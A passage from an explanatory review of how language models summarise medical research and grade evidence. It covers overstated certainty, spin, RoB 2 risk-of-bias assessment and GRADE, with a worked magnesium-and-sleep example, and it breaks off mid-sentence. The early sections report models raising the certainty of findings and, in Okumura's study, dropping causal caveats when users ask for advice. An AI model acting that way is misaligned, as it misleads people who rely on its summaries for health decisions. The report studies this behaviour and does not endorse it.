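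People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, and their agreement is only 0.25 on a statistic similar to kappa. GPT-5.4-mini's judgments were closer to the average opinion than a typical person's were, but many of its individual judgments are debatable. Errors in both directions would inflate the total number of changes in certainty, so the balance between increases and decreases is more informative than the total.

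The same judge found changed certainty in 23.9% of human-written news texts about the same findings, compared with 44% to 75% for the small models. Belem and colleagues caution that this isn't a controlled comparison, since the human writers had more context and different goals.

When small models worked with whole abstracts, 15% to 25% of claims changed in certainty. Claims became more certain three to eleven times as often as they became less certain. Working with a whole abstract is closer to what a chatbot does when it cites a paper, but the researchers haven't fully validated their method for matching claims in the two texts.

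Repeated paraphrasing can increase overstatement. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. The radiology result is a concern for research systems in which one agent summarises a page and another rewrites the summary.

Adding instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve certainty reduced the share of changed news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. Only the instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases close to balance. This fits the ForceBench result that naming the problem works better than asking for support in general.

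Changing the temperature is a less dependable remedy. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that making the output deterministic led to more changes in certainty, most of them upwards. The two teams measured different things and used different models, so both results could be right.

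### When the user wants advice

Whether a model warns that a correlation may not be causal depends heavily on what the user asks for. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with a correlation that did not establish a cause. In one, employees wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI, but the firm had also improved its workflow. Okumura gave the scenarios to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked for either academic analysis or management advice.

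A response passed if it named a specific reason for doubt, such as a confounder. Between 92% and 100% of the academic answers passed, depending on the model, compared with 7% to 18% of the advice responses. The high academic scores are unsurprising because that prompt explicitly asked about causal relationships. Nearly all the advice responses that passed came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted to act on the finding or present it to colleagues, and only 1 of 200 responses passed.

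The models could identify the problem when prompted. After Okumura asked them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", between 73% and 100% of answers passed. Six scenarios on one subject are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 also did the scoring, and Okumura checked 50 of that model's own answers. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to take magnesium is also asking for advice, and few people would think to ask a follow-up question about causation.

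### Spin in abstracts

Sometimes the source itself is misleading. Researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a study's results look better than they are. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, describe three main kinds: reporting outcomes selectively, drawing conclusions that the results don't justify, and extending the results to people the trial didn't study. They cite audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts from trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

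Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether spin sways models. They used abstracts from 30 cancer trials that found no significant effect on the main outcome, and versions that other researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. One original abstract concluded that a treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, with results "slightly favoring" the treatment. The rewritten version said the treatment was not more effective.

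The team asked 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised the rating by 3.38 points on average. In an earlier study with the same abstracts, it raised human experts' ratings by 0.71 points.

Some of the change in the models' ratings may be reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes report different results as well as using different wording. In one pair, the original emphasises a benefit in a subgroup of patients, while the rewritten version gives the overall result, which was not significant. But the experts saw the same differences and changed their ratings much less.

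Models that could recognise spin were still influenced by it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 97% accurate at identifying whether an abstract contained spin, and GPT-4o Mini was 85% accurate. Yet even the models that were more than 80% accurate reacted to spin more strongly than the experts did. The models' plain-language summaries also reproduced the spin, and three models that rated the summaries gave higher benefit scores to those based on abstracts with spin.

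Yun and colleagues reduced the effect in 22 models, all now old, by having them look for spin before rating the treatment. This cut the average difference from 3.38 to 1.14 points, while telling the models whether the abstract contained spin cut it to 1.94. On a second set of 150 abstracts from other medical fields, telling the models worked better, so the best prompt seems to depend on the material.

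### How much of the problem comes from human writers

Human authors and press offices overstate findings too, so models may partly be repeating what they read. In Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, 54% of the original abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. In *RIGOURATE* (2026), which compares the claims in scientific papers with the papers' own evidence, the more overstated claims used words such as "will", "fully" and "exactly" more often.

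Even the publicity for research on this problem overstates the findings. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that models gave "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether conclusions were broader than those in the source, and a broader conclusion is not necessarily inaccurate. The 73% also came from a single model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, under the prompt that made generalisation most common.

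Models may overstate findings more when they can read only the abstract, as often happens with paywalled papers. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly each section of about 14,000 articles stated the main result. In six of the eight journals, the discussion section made the weakest claim. The ratings come from one model and the journals from one publisher, but a model that reads only abstracts would miss much of the caution in those discussions.

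But the models can't have inherited all of their overstatement from their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each text with its own source, as did Belem and colleagues, so they counted only what the model had changed. The *NEJM Journal Watch* writers worked from the same articles as the models and did not generalise significantly more than the articles did.

Language models may now also influence how confidently papers state their findings. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. This drop is consistent with researchers using models to write their abstracts, but fashions in scientific writing could have changed for other reasons.

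Overstatement is also harder to catch when it comes from the source itself. If an abstract overstates the evidence that magnesium improves sleep and a chatbot repeats the claim, even a strict comparison of the two will show no discrepancy. Someone has to read the full paper and judge whether its methods justify the conclusion.

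## Can models judge how well a single study was designed and run?

Language models are fairly good at finding what a trial report says about its methods, but much less reliable at judging how far those methods could have distorted the result. In two published tests, a model's verdicts matched the experts' less often than if it had given every trial the same verdict. But human experts also disagree with each other about many trials, so the models' low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the task.

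Most of these tests use RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for judging risk of bias in randomised trials, or its simpler predecessor, RoB 1.

### How RoB 2 reaches a verdict

Suppose researchers follow up the magnesium study with a randomised trial of 120 adults who sleep badly. A computer at a central pharmacy assigns half of them to take magnesium and half to take nothing. After eight weeks, the participants report how long they take to fall asleep.

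An assessor using RoB 2 looks for bias in five domains. In each one, the assessor answers several signalling questions, mostly about what happened in the trial. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". A fixed rule then turns the answers into a suggested verdict of "low" risk, "some concerns" or "high" risk.

| Domain | What the assessor asks | In the magnesium trial | Verdict |
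|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Was the order random, and hidden from the people recruiting? Do the groups differ more than chance would explain? | The pharmacy's computer assigned the groups, and they look similar. | Low |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | Did people know their group? If so, did being in a trial change the treatment they got? Did the analysis keep people in their assigned groups? | Everyone knew, but nobody changed treatment because of the trial, and the analysis kept the groups intact. | Low |
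| Missing data | Are there results for nearly everyone? If not, could the people who left have had different results? | Nine people left each group, and some may have left because they still slept badly. | Some concerns |
| Measurement | Could knowing the treatment have influenced the measurement? | Participants reported their own sleep and knew what they had taken. | High |
| Selection of the reported result | Did the researchers pick this result from several because it looked good? | They followed a plan that they had published in advance. | Low |

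Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019) set out the rule for each domain in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*. For measurement, the assessor first asks whether the method was inappropriate or differed between the groups. Here both answers are no. The assessor then asks whether the person measuring the outcome knew which treatment the participant had received. The answer is yes, because participants measured their own sleep. That knowledge could have influenced their reports, so the last question is whether it was likely to. "Probably no" leads to a rating of "some concerns", and "probably yes" leads to "high".

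According to the guidance, influence is more likely when people strongly believe in a treatment, such as homeopathy. People who volunteer for a magnesium trial may well expect magnesium to work, so "probably yes" seems to me the right default, though another assessor could reasonably disagree.

*Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) defines the overall verdict as the least favourable one across the domains, so a single answer of "probably" was enough to put the magnesium result at high risk of bias. Several domains with "some concerns" can also add up to "high", and reviewers may override a suggested verdict if they explain why.

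RoB 2 rates one result at a time. In Cochrane's example, a trial's result for deaths at the end of treatment is at low risk of bias, but its result for deaths two years later may be at high risk. If the magnesium trial had also measured blood magnesium with an automated test, the measurement domain would be "low" for that result, because knowing which treatment a patient received can't change the reading.

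The assessor must also choose between judging the effect of assigning people to take magnesium, regardless of whether they take it, and the effect of taking it as instructed. The second is harder to estimate without bias, because people who keep taking a supplement may differ from those who stop.

RoB 1 has no signalling questions. Assessors directly rate each of seven areas, such as randomisation, blinding and missing data, as "low", "unclear" or "high".

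Other tools cover other kinds of study. *ROBINS-I V2*, from a group led by Jonathan Sterne and Julian Higgins, is used to judge the risk of bias in one result from a non-randomised study of a treatment, such as the original magnesium study. AMSTAR 2 is used to judge how well researchers carried out a systematic review, including how thoroughly they searched for studies.

### How models compare with human graders

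Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, had ChatGPT-4o apply RoB 1 to 75 trials in February 2025 and compared its ratings with those in published Cochrane reviews. The ratings for overall risk of bias matched in 50.7% of the trials, compared with 37.1% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.22.

The Cochrane reviewers had rated 53 of the 75 trials high risk, so answering "high" every time would have scored 70.7%, though with a kappa of 0.

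ChatGPT-4o's main mistake was leniency. Of the 53 trials that the reviewers rated high-risk, it rated 12 low and 13 uncertain. The reviewers agreed with 28 of its 30 "high" ratings. One likely reason for the leniency is that Rose and colleagues gave it only the methods section of each paper, and problems such as dropouts often appear only in the results. They had planned the study when ChatGPT couldn't process much more text than that.

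Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with RoB 2 on 20 trials for the effect of assignment to treatment and 20 for the effect of adhering to it. Claude assessed each trial twice. Its overall risk-of-bias judgments matched Cochrane's 57.5% of the time for assignment and 70% for adherence.

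Three trained reviewers assessed the same trials and settled their differences by discussion. Their verdicts matched Cochrane's much more often:

| Test | Model | Same verdict every time | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, RoB 1 | 50.7% | 70.7% | 16% to 81% in earlier studies |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RoB 2, assignment | 57.5% | 60% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RoB 2, adherence | 70% | 100% | 100% |

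The last row looks odd because Cochrane had rated all 20 of the adherence trials high risk, mostly because trial reports contain so little information about whether participants stuck to their treatment. A model that understood this would have rated every trial high risk and scored 100%. For assignment, Cochrane gave 12 of the 20 trials "some concerns", so Claude did slightly worse than it would have by always choosing that verdict. The samples are small, but this study offers the fairest comparison between a model and people, since both graded the same trials and the team compared both with the same published verdicts.

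Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, ran a larger test between March and May 2025. They gave four models the full text of 100 trials that Cochrane reviewers had rated with RoB 1, and of 100 trials that other teams had rated with RoB 2 for meta-analyses in leading medical journals. Each model assessed every trial twice, so the researchers could also measure how well it agreed with itself. The figures are kappas:

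| Model | RoB 1: with people | RoB 1: with itself | RoB 2: with people | RoB 2: with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

For RoB 2, the confidence interval for agreement with people includes zero for all four models, so the data are compatible with no agreement beyond chance.

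The results for the two tools differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Their RoB 1 figures cover the seven separate areas, while their RoB 2 figures cover only the overall verdict, which is harder to get right. The RoB 2 trials also came from six meta-analyses, so the results depend heavily on how six teams applied the tool.

Unlike ChatGPT-4o in the earlier test, these models were mostly too strict with RoB 2. Three of them flagged at least some concerns in 94% to 98% of the trials that the published reviewers had doubted, but also in many of the other trials. Gemini Flash 2.0, however, rated only 5% of the high-risk trials as high risk.

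Missing documents explain some of this strictness. To judge whether researchers selected a favourable result, an assessor needs the trial's original plan. The models failed to retrieve publicly available plans, even after finding the registration numbers. Nyrhi and colleagues ran the models without any extra features, which probably ruled out a proper web search. But when Nyrhi's team filled in the published verdict for that domain, overall agreement barely changed for ChatGPT o3 (0.05) and rose only to 0.19 for DeepSeek v3.

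Human reviewers who have agreed on how to apply RoB 2 do much better than the models did, but those who haven't may do little better. Nyrhi and colleagues cite kappas of 0.15 to 0.20 as typical for trained reviewers using the tool, not far above the best model's 0.13. Minozzi and colleagues' raters reached 0.42 after about 40 hours of preparation, and the three Lanzhou reviewers reached 0.57 on overall risk for assignment after a week of training together.

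Zhou and Hu (2025), in *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, had ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 use several tools to grade 91 sports-science papers that people had already graded. They measured agreement with entropy, which is 0 when all three raters (the person and the two models) give the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. Average entropy was 0.17 for PEDro (a simple checklist for physiotherapy trials), 0.57 for RoB 2 and 0.70 for AMSTAR 2.

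Zhou and Hu call an average entropy of 0.70 "moderately high" consistency, which is generous. An item's entropy is 0.92 when two of the three raters agree and 1.58 when all three differ, so an average of 0.70 means the raters were not unanimous on between 44% and 76% of the AMSTAR 2 items. For PEDro, which has only two possible scores per item, they were not unanimous on about 18%. The measure also doesn't show whether the models disagreed with the person or with each other.

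### Why facts are easier than verdicts

Models do better on narrow questions about what happened in a trial. ChatGPT-4o agreed with Cochrane on 78.7% of randomisation ratings (kappa 0.54), compared with 50.7% of overall risk ratings. Rose and colleagues suggest that randomisation is easier to assess objectively. They also note that the model may have seen Cochrane's published ratings during training, which could have helped it most on individual areas such as randomisation.

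The Lanzhou results follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the three human reviewers on 83% of signalling questions, 74% of domain verdicts and 65% of overall verdicts for assignment.

Part of this decline comes from combining several judgments. A model that judges each of five domains correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, will get all five right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Its overall verdict can still be correct if it gets one domain wrong, but each domain adds another chance of a false "high", and one is enough for the whole result to be rated high risk.

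Claude also applied the rules badly, sometimes giving the wrong verdict when its own answers should have led to the right one. When Huang and colleagues in Lanzhou replaced its domain verdicts with those the official rule produced from its answers, accuracy rose from 55% to 95% on deviations from treatment (for adherence) and from 70% to 90% on overall risk of bias.

Even the factual questions sometimes require more than finding the relevant sentence. In one trial, a psychologist generated the randomisation list with Excel's RAND function. Claude extracted this detail, then answered that there was no information about whether the order was random. It also confused outcomes that patients reported themselves with outcomes that a separate assessor measured. The difference matters because blinding an assessor doesn't help when patients report their own outcomes.

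Other questions have no answer in the paper. Some Cochrane reviewers assumed that a trial had concealed its randomisation properly because an experienced network had run it and had probably left out the details to save space. The official guidance allows this, and recommends answering "probably yes" for a large trial run by an experienced unit and published in a journal with strict word limits. The Lanzhou reviewers relied only on the main text of each paper, which helps explain why they agreed with Cochrane on just 80% of the randomisation verdicts. A model can't determine from the paper alone which convention the reviewers followed.

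### The right sentence and the wrong verdict

The LogiMed-RoB benchmark, published in September 2026, tests separately whether models can find the evidence and whether they can judge it. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models short passages from 659 trials. Each model had to pick out the sentences relevant to a particular kind of bias and then rate the risk of that bias. The researchers compared both answers with those of experts who had used RoB 1.

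When models picked nearly the same sentences as the experts, Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave a different verdict in 18.6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 26%, GPT 5.1 in 27%, and Baichuan M2, a medical model, in 40%. For one trial of the diabetes drug vildagliptin, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right evidence about blinding, an acknowledgement that everyone knew who was taking the drug, but rated the risk of bias differently from the experts. Experts might disagree with each other about that trial too, because it measured blood cells, and knowing the treatment may not affect a cell count. Some of the disagreements counted as "reasoning failures" are therefore probably differences of opinion.

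Giving one model only the sentences that the experts had chosen didn't improve its judgments either. It agreed with the experts on 61.4% of items, compared with 64.2% when it had to find the sentences itself. The researchers suggest that the isolated sentences lacked context needed for the verdict.

They also report that 32% to 48% of all answers were "blind guesses", meaning that the model reached the right verdict but chose the wrong sentences. This label is too harsh. The researchers divided the number of sentences that both the model and the experts chose by the number that either chose, and required a score of at least 0.8. If the experts chose one sentence and the model chose that sentence plus another, the score is 0.5, so a correct verdict counts as a blind guess. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the rate for Gemini 3 Flash from 46.5% to 3.1%.

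One of the paper's examples is a trial of treatments for bullous pemphigoid, a blistering skin disease. The question was whether missing data could have biased the result. The experts chose a sentence saying that the researchers had decided to recruit 256 patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose two sentences about which patients the analysis included and how the researchers filled in missing data. These seem more relevant than the experts' choice, but the model's answer counted as a blind guess.

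The other half of the benchmark uses RoB 2 and 626 results from 201 trials. It lets researchers compare the experts' domain verdicts with both the verdicts the model gave directly and those the official rule should produce from the model's answers to the signalling questions.

| Model | Verdict given directly | Verdict derived from the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 71% |
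| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 66% |
| GPT 5.1 | 55% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% | 67% |

Apart from Llama 4 Maverick, these models are newer than those in the other tests, though they also have successors now. They don't look clearly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose domain verdicts matched Cochrane's about 65% of the time in the Lanzhou study, but the trials and prompts were different. Applying the rule separately helped the weaker Llama model most, which suggests that stronger models' errors come more from answering the questions differently than experts would than from misapplying the rule.

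The paper's main claim is that small errors compound. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered or skipped the follow-up questions 98.9% of the time, but its answers and verdicts were consistent throughout for only 45.1% of results. Most of that drop comes from one domain, deviations from the intended treatment, where its verdict matched its own answers 58% of the time. In the other four domains, they matched 88% to 99% of the time. Multiplying those four rates gives about 81%, and including the weak domain lowers it to 47%.

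The scoring in that domain may be wrong. In one worked example, participants and staff knew who was getting which treatment, the trial itself caused no deviations from the plan, and the analysis was appropriate. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the risk low. Huang and colleagues count this as an error and give "some concerns" as the correct verdict. But these answers are the same as in the invented magnesium trial, and the official guidance by Higgins and colleagues maps them to "low". Many trials can't hide the treatment from participants, so if the scoring program contains the same mistake, it could have marked many consistent answers as inconsistent.

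In a second example with a similar problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro found some concerns in four domains and rated the overall risk high. The researchers treat this rating as a serious violation of the rules, although the guidance allows a high rating when several concerns together substantially lower confidence in the result.

The paper also reports that strong models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, but its figures conflict. It reports that in 805 of 2,769 domain verdicts (29%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, either the direct verdict or the derived one was correct, but not both. The two must differ in all of these cases, but elsewhere the paper reports that they differed only 12% of the time. The comparison with expert verdicts in the table above doesn't depend on these counts, and it is more useful for deciding whether to trust a model's grade.

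### Is the sample large enough?

Finding the number of participants is harder than it sounds because a trial report usually contains several such numbers. The magnesium trial randomised 120 people and had results for 102. A model that took 102 as the number randomised would count no dropouts and rate the risk of bias from missing data as "low" instead of "some concerns".

In the Lanzhou study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misidentified how many people the researchers had randomised or how many had finished, calculated the wrong percentage, and then carried the error into later questions about whether the missing data mattered.

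RoB 2 doesn't assess whether a trial's sample is large enough. In a small trial, chance alone can put more of the good sleepers in one group. Higgins and colleagues don't count this as bias, because it doesn't push results in a consistent direction and the confidence interval already allows for it. A carefully run trial of 20 people can therefore be at low risk of bias in every domain. Even if a chatbot reports this verdict accurately, a reader could easily take it to mean that the evidence is strong. GRADE accounts for small numbers separately, as imprecision in the whole body of evidence.

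To decide whether 120 people are enough, someone has to say how large a difference the trial should be able to detect. For two equal groups, a standard formula for the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

Here *d* is the difference to detect and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. If the time people take to fall asleep has an SD of 25 minutes, detecting a 12-minute difference requires 69 people per group, or 138 in total. Detecting a seven-minute difference requires 200 per group, or 400 in total. The trial of 120 people is somewhat too small to detect a 12-minute difference and far too small to detect a seven-minute one.

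A model can easily calculate how many participants a trial needed once it has the inputs. Choosing them is harder, because the paper may not report the standard deviation, and the smallest difference worth detecting depends on what matters to patients. Researchers also have reasons to choose inputs that make their trial look large enough.

The pemphigoid trial shows how much depends on that choice. It tested whether starting treatment with the antibiotic doxycycline was an acceptable alternative to the steroid prednisolone. The researchers expected doxycycline to be 25 percentage points less effective and accepted a difference of up to 37 points, which required 234 participants. A limit closer to 25 would have needed an "unrealistically large sample size", according to the passage in the benchmark. With 256 patients, the trial was large enough for the researchers' question, but it would have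 to be much larger to inform a patient who would accept a loss of only 30 points.

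## Can models rate the certainty of a whole body of evidence?

Systems that combine a language model with fixed rules can match human reviewers on most of the separate judgments in a GRADE rating, but match the overall rating less often. In one test published in 2026, the best system agreed with reviewers on about 80% of the separate judgments and on 55% to 70% of the overall ratings, depending on the model. In another test, models graded medical claims without seeing the studies behind them and did no better than guessing.

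### How GRADE works

GRADE applies to one question and one outcome at a time. According to BMJ Best Practice, an online reference for doctors, reviewers first decide which people the question is about, which alternatives to compare and which outcomes matter most to patients. They then estimate the effect on each outcome, ideally from a systematic review, and rate how certain they are of each estimate.

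Reviewers first rate evidence from randomised trials as high certainty and evidence from observational studies as low certainty, as Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*. Reviewers then lower the rating if they find any of five kinds of problem.

Suppose a systematic review finds four randomised trials of magnesium for people who sleep badly. Together they include 600 people, half of whom took magnesium for three months. One outcome is whether people started taking prescription sleeping pills. In the magnesium groups 45 of 300 people (15%) did, compared with 60 of 300 (20%) in the comparison groups. The risk ratio, which is the first risk divided by the second, is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 1.07.

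| Reason to rate down | What the reviewer asks | In the magnesium trials | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could flaws in the trials have distorted the result? | Everyone knew who was taking magnesium, and people taking nothing may have been quicker to ask for pills. | −1 |
| Inconsistency | Do the trials disagree in ways that nobody can explain? | All four found a similar reduction. | 0 |
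| Indirectness | Did the trials study the right people, treatments and outcomes? | Yes. | 0 |
| Imprecision | Is the estimate too uncertain because of chance? | The interval includes no effect, and the trials are too small. | −1 |
| Publication bias | Are some studies missing, perhaps because they found nothing? | The reviewers found no sign of unpublished trials. | 0 |

Lowering the rating two levels from high, past moderate, gives low certainty. This means magnesium may reduce the use of sleeping pills, but the true effect could be quite different from the estimate.

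A problem usually lowers the rating by one level, and it can fall by at most three levels, to very low. Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues explain in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* that one very severe problem can lower the rating by two levels. Their example is a set of trials that all failed to conceal the assignment or blind anyone to the treatment, and lost more than half of their patients.

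Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence if it has none of the five problems. The main reasons to do so are a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and confounding that would have worked against the result. For example, magnesium users might have slept better despite being older and sicker than other people. The original magnesium study of 48 adults doesn't qualify for a higher rating. It starts at low, and its small size and confounding would probably reduce that to very low.

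### Why 600 people are too few

Rating imprecision relies more on calculation than the other ratings do. In the magnesium trials, 5 fewer people per 100 started taking sleeping pills. The confidence interval runs from 9.4 fewer to 1.4 more, so the data are compatible with both a substantial benefit and slight harm.

Reviewers also check whether the trials together include as many people as a single well-planned trial would need. GRADE's term for this number is the optimal information size. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number needed in each group is

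n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, and 1.96 and 0.84 again stand for 5% significance and 80% power. With risks of 20% and 15%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 902

Together, the four trials have 300 people per group, a third of the number they need. That would be a reason to rate down the certainty of the evidence even if the confidence interval had excluded no effect, because significant results from small trials tend to be exaggerated. But the number needed depends on the size of the effect that reviewers want to detect. To detect a fall from 20% to 12%, the trials would need only about 325 people per group, which they nearly have.

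In a more detailed approach, reviewers count how many decision thresholds the confidence interval crosses. These thresholds mark the boundaries between trivial, small, moderate and large effects, and the more the interval crosses, the further reviewers rate down. Suppose a panel sets the threshold for a small benefit at 2 fewer people per 100 and for a moderate benefit at 6 fewer. The magnesium interval crosses both, so the panel could rate down two levels for imprecision. Combined with the one level for risk of bias, this would make the certainty very low instead of low.

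The interval around a statistically significant result can also cross two thresholds. Sousa-Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision*, give the example of six trials comparing metformin with the contraceptive pill in 199 women with polycystic ovary syndrome. The women taking metformin ended up with a lower body mass index, but the interval for the difference ran from a trivial effect to a moderate one.

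Imprecision is also hard to separate from inconsistency. Reviewers usually pool trials with a random-effects model, which widens the confidence interval when the trials disagree. They can then rate the evidence down twice for the same disagreement, contrary to GRADE's guidance.

The same team recalculated 8,703 Cochrane meta-analyses with a fixed-effect model, whose interval does not widen when trials disagree. The interval crossed at least one threshold in 68% of them, compared with 84% under a random-effects model. The team suggests rating imprecision by the thresholds that the fixed-effect interval crosses, and inconsistency by the thresholds that only the random-effects interval crosses. A program could easily count these, but someone has to choose the thresholds first.

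### How often people agree

Experienced reviewers take a median of about 30 minutes to grade one outcome, according to research cited by Šuster and colleagues. Reviewers also often disagree. Hartling and colleagues found kappas of only 0.44 and 0.18 between pairs of reviewers. They tend to agree more on imprecision and risk of bias, while indirectness requires the most judgment.

A checklist can help raters agree with each other without bringing them much closer to an expert's ratings. Llewellyn and colleagues tested a tool in which a person answers factual questions about a meta-analysis and a statistical model turns the answers into a GRADE rating. Two people who used it independently reached a weighted kappa of 0.79 on the overall rating. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close. In this study, ratings one level apart earned 89% of full credit, so the figure isn't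 directly comparable with Hartling's.

The researchers then compared the tool with a longstanding member of the GRADE Working Group on 15 Cochrane reviews in mental health. This time the person using the tool had never used GRADE, and the weighted kappa was only 0.11. It rose to 0.35 after the team adjusted the tool to address the disagreements, but they tested the adjusted version on the same reviews, so 0.35 is probably an overestimate. With so few reviews, the confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.87.

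Some of the remaining disagreements arose because the tool added up many small concerns, while the expert mostly ignored any concern too small to justify a lower rating on its own. The expert also lowered one rating because of specialist knowledge of the treatment, which the checklist couldn't capture.

Fixed rules do better when people supply the difficult inputs. In *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) applied such rules to 374 comparisons between treatments. The inputs included ratings of each study's risk of bias and of how directly it addressed the question. The rules produced a suggested GRADE rating, which two reviewers could confirm or change. The suggestion matched the reviewers' consensus for all 292 comparisons based on a single study and for 96% of the other 82.

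These results overstate how well the rules work. The reviewers saw the suggested rating before making their own, so they may have been inclined to accept it. Most of the comparisons involved only one study, so there was no inconsistency between studies to rate. The rules also covered only three of the five domains, leaving out imprecision and publication bias.

### Tests of automated systems

Before language models became common, Šuster and colleagues trained a smaller neural network on 13,440 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had graded. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of real problems that a system finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The network scored 0.78 on risk of bias and 0.75 on imprecision, but only 0.3 to 0.4 on the other three reasons for rating evidence down, which had far fewer training examples.

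It scored 0.5 for the overall grade. Its inputs included parts of the review's text, such as the authors' conclusions, so it had more information than the study results alone.

URSE, a tool that applies an adapted version of GRADE, does somewhat better. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) reports that URSE agreed with human evaluators on 63.2% of grades from 115 Cochrane reviews, with a kappa of 0.44. Together, these figures imply about 34% agreement by chance alone. Hartling's better pair of reviewers had the same kappa, but on different reviews.

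| What URSE judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imprecision, from the number of participants | 97% |
| Risk of bias | 73% |
| Inconsistency, from a statistic called I² | 90% |
| Quality of the systematic review, using AMSTAR | 98% |

If errors on these four judgments were independent, URSE would get all four right 62% of the time (0.97 × 0.73 × 0.90 × 0.98). That is close to its overall agreement of 63.2%, but the match may be partly a coincidence, because one wrong judgment doesn't always change the final grade. Most of the errors are in judging risk of bias.

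URSE gets its high scores partly by replacing difficult questions with easier ones. The number of participants doesn't show whether the confidence interval crosses an important threshold. I² estimates how much of the variation between trials reflects real differences rather than chance. It can be high when large, precise trials differ by amounts too small to matter to a patient. The quality of the systematic review isn't one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty. URSE's developers advise against full automation and suggest combining the tool with human evaluation.

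Few automated tools have got much further. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a review of research up to February 2025, found 12 tools for grading studies or bodies of evidence. Half were still experimental and needed human supervision.

### Dividing the work between a model and fixed rules

The most detailed recent test comes from Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*. Their system carries out most of a systematic review, from finding studies to writing the manuscript, and rates certainty near the end. It groups all the reports of a study together, which helps to avoid counting the same trial twice. It splits the GRADE rating between a language model and an ordinary program:

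| Step | Decided by |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias | The model |
| Imprecision | The program, from the confidence interval, thresholds set in advance and the optimal information size |
| Smallest and largest total reduction allowed | The program |
| Total reduction within that range | The model |
| Final check and conversion to a grade | The program |

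Because problems can overlap, the total reduction must fall between the largest single reduction and the sum of all five, up to a maximum of three levels. In the magnesium example, risk of bias and imprecision each lower the rating by one level, so the model can choose a total reduction of one level (moderate certainty) or two (low certainty). Two is right because the lack of blinding and the small samples are separate problems. If one unusual trial had caused both inconsistency and imprecision, a total of one might be fairer.

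The model can also label a problem as borderline, which the program treats as a choice between two adjacent values, such as zero or one. The program for imprecision handles only outcomes that either happen or don't, so it couldn't rate the evidence on how long people take to fall asleep.

Xie and colleagues tested the system on 100 analyses, each from a different published review. Every system received the same risk-of-bias ratings and statistical results, and none could search the web. Two researchers had written the reference ratings. The team ran the comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and then with GPT-6.1 Terra:

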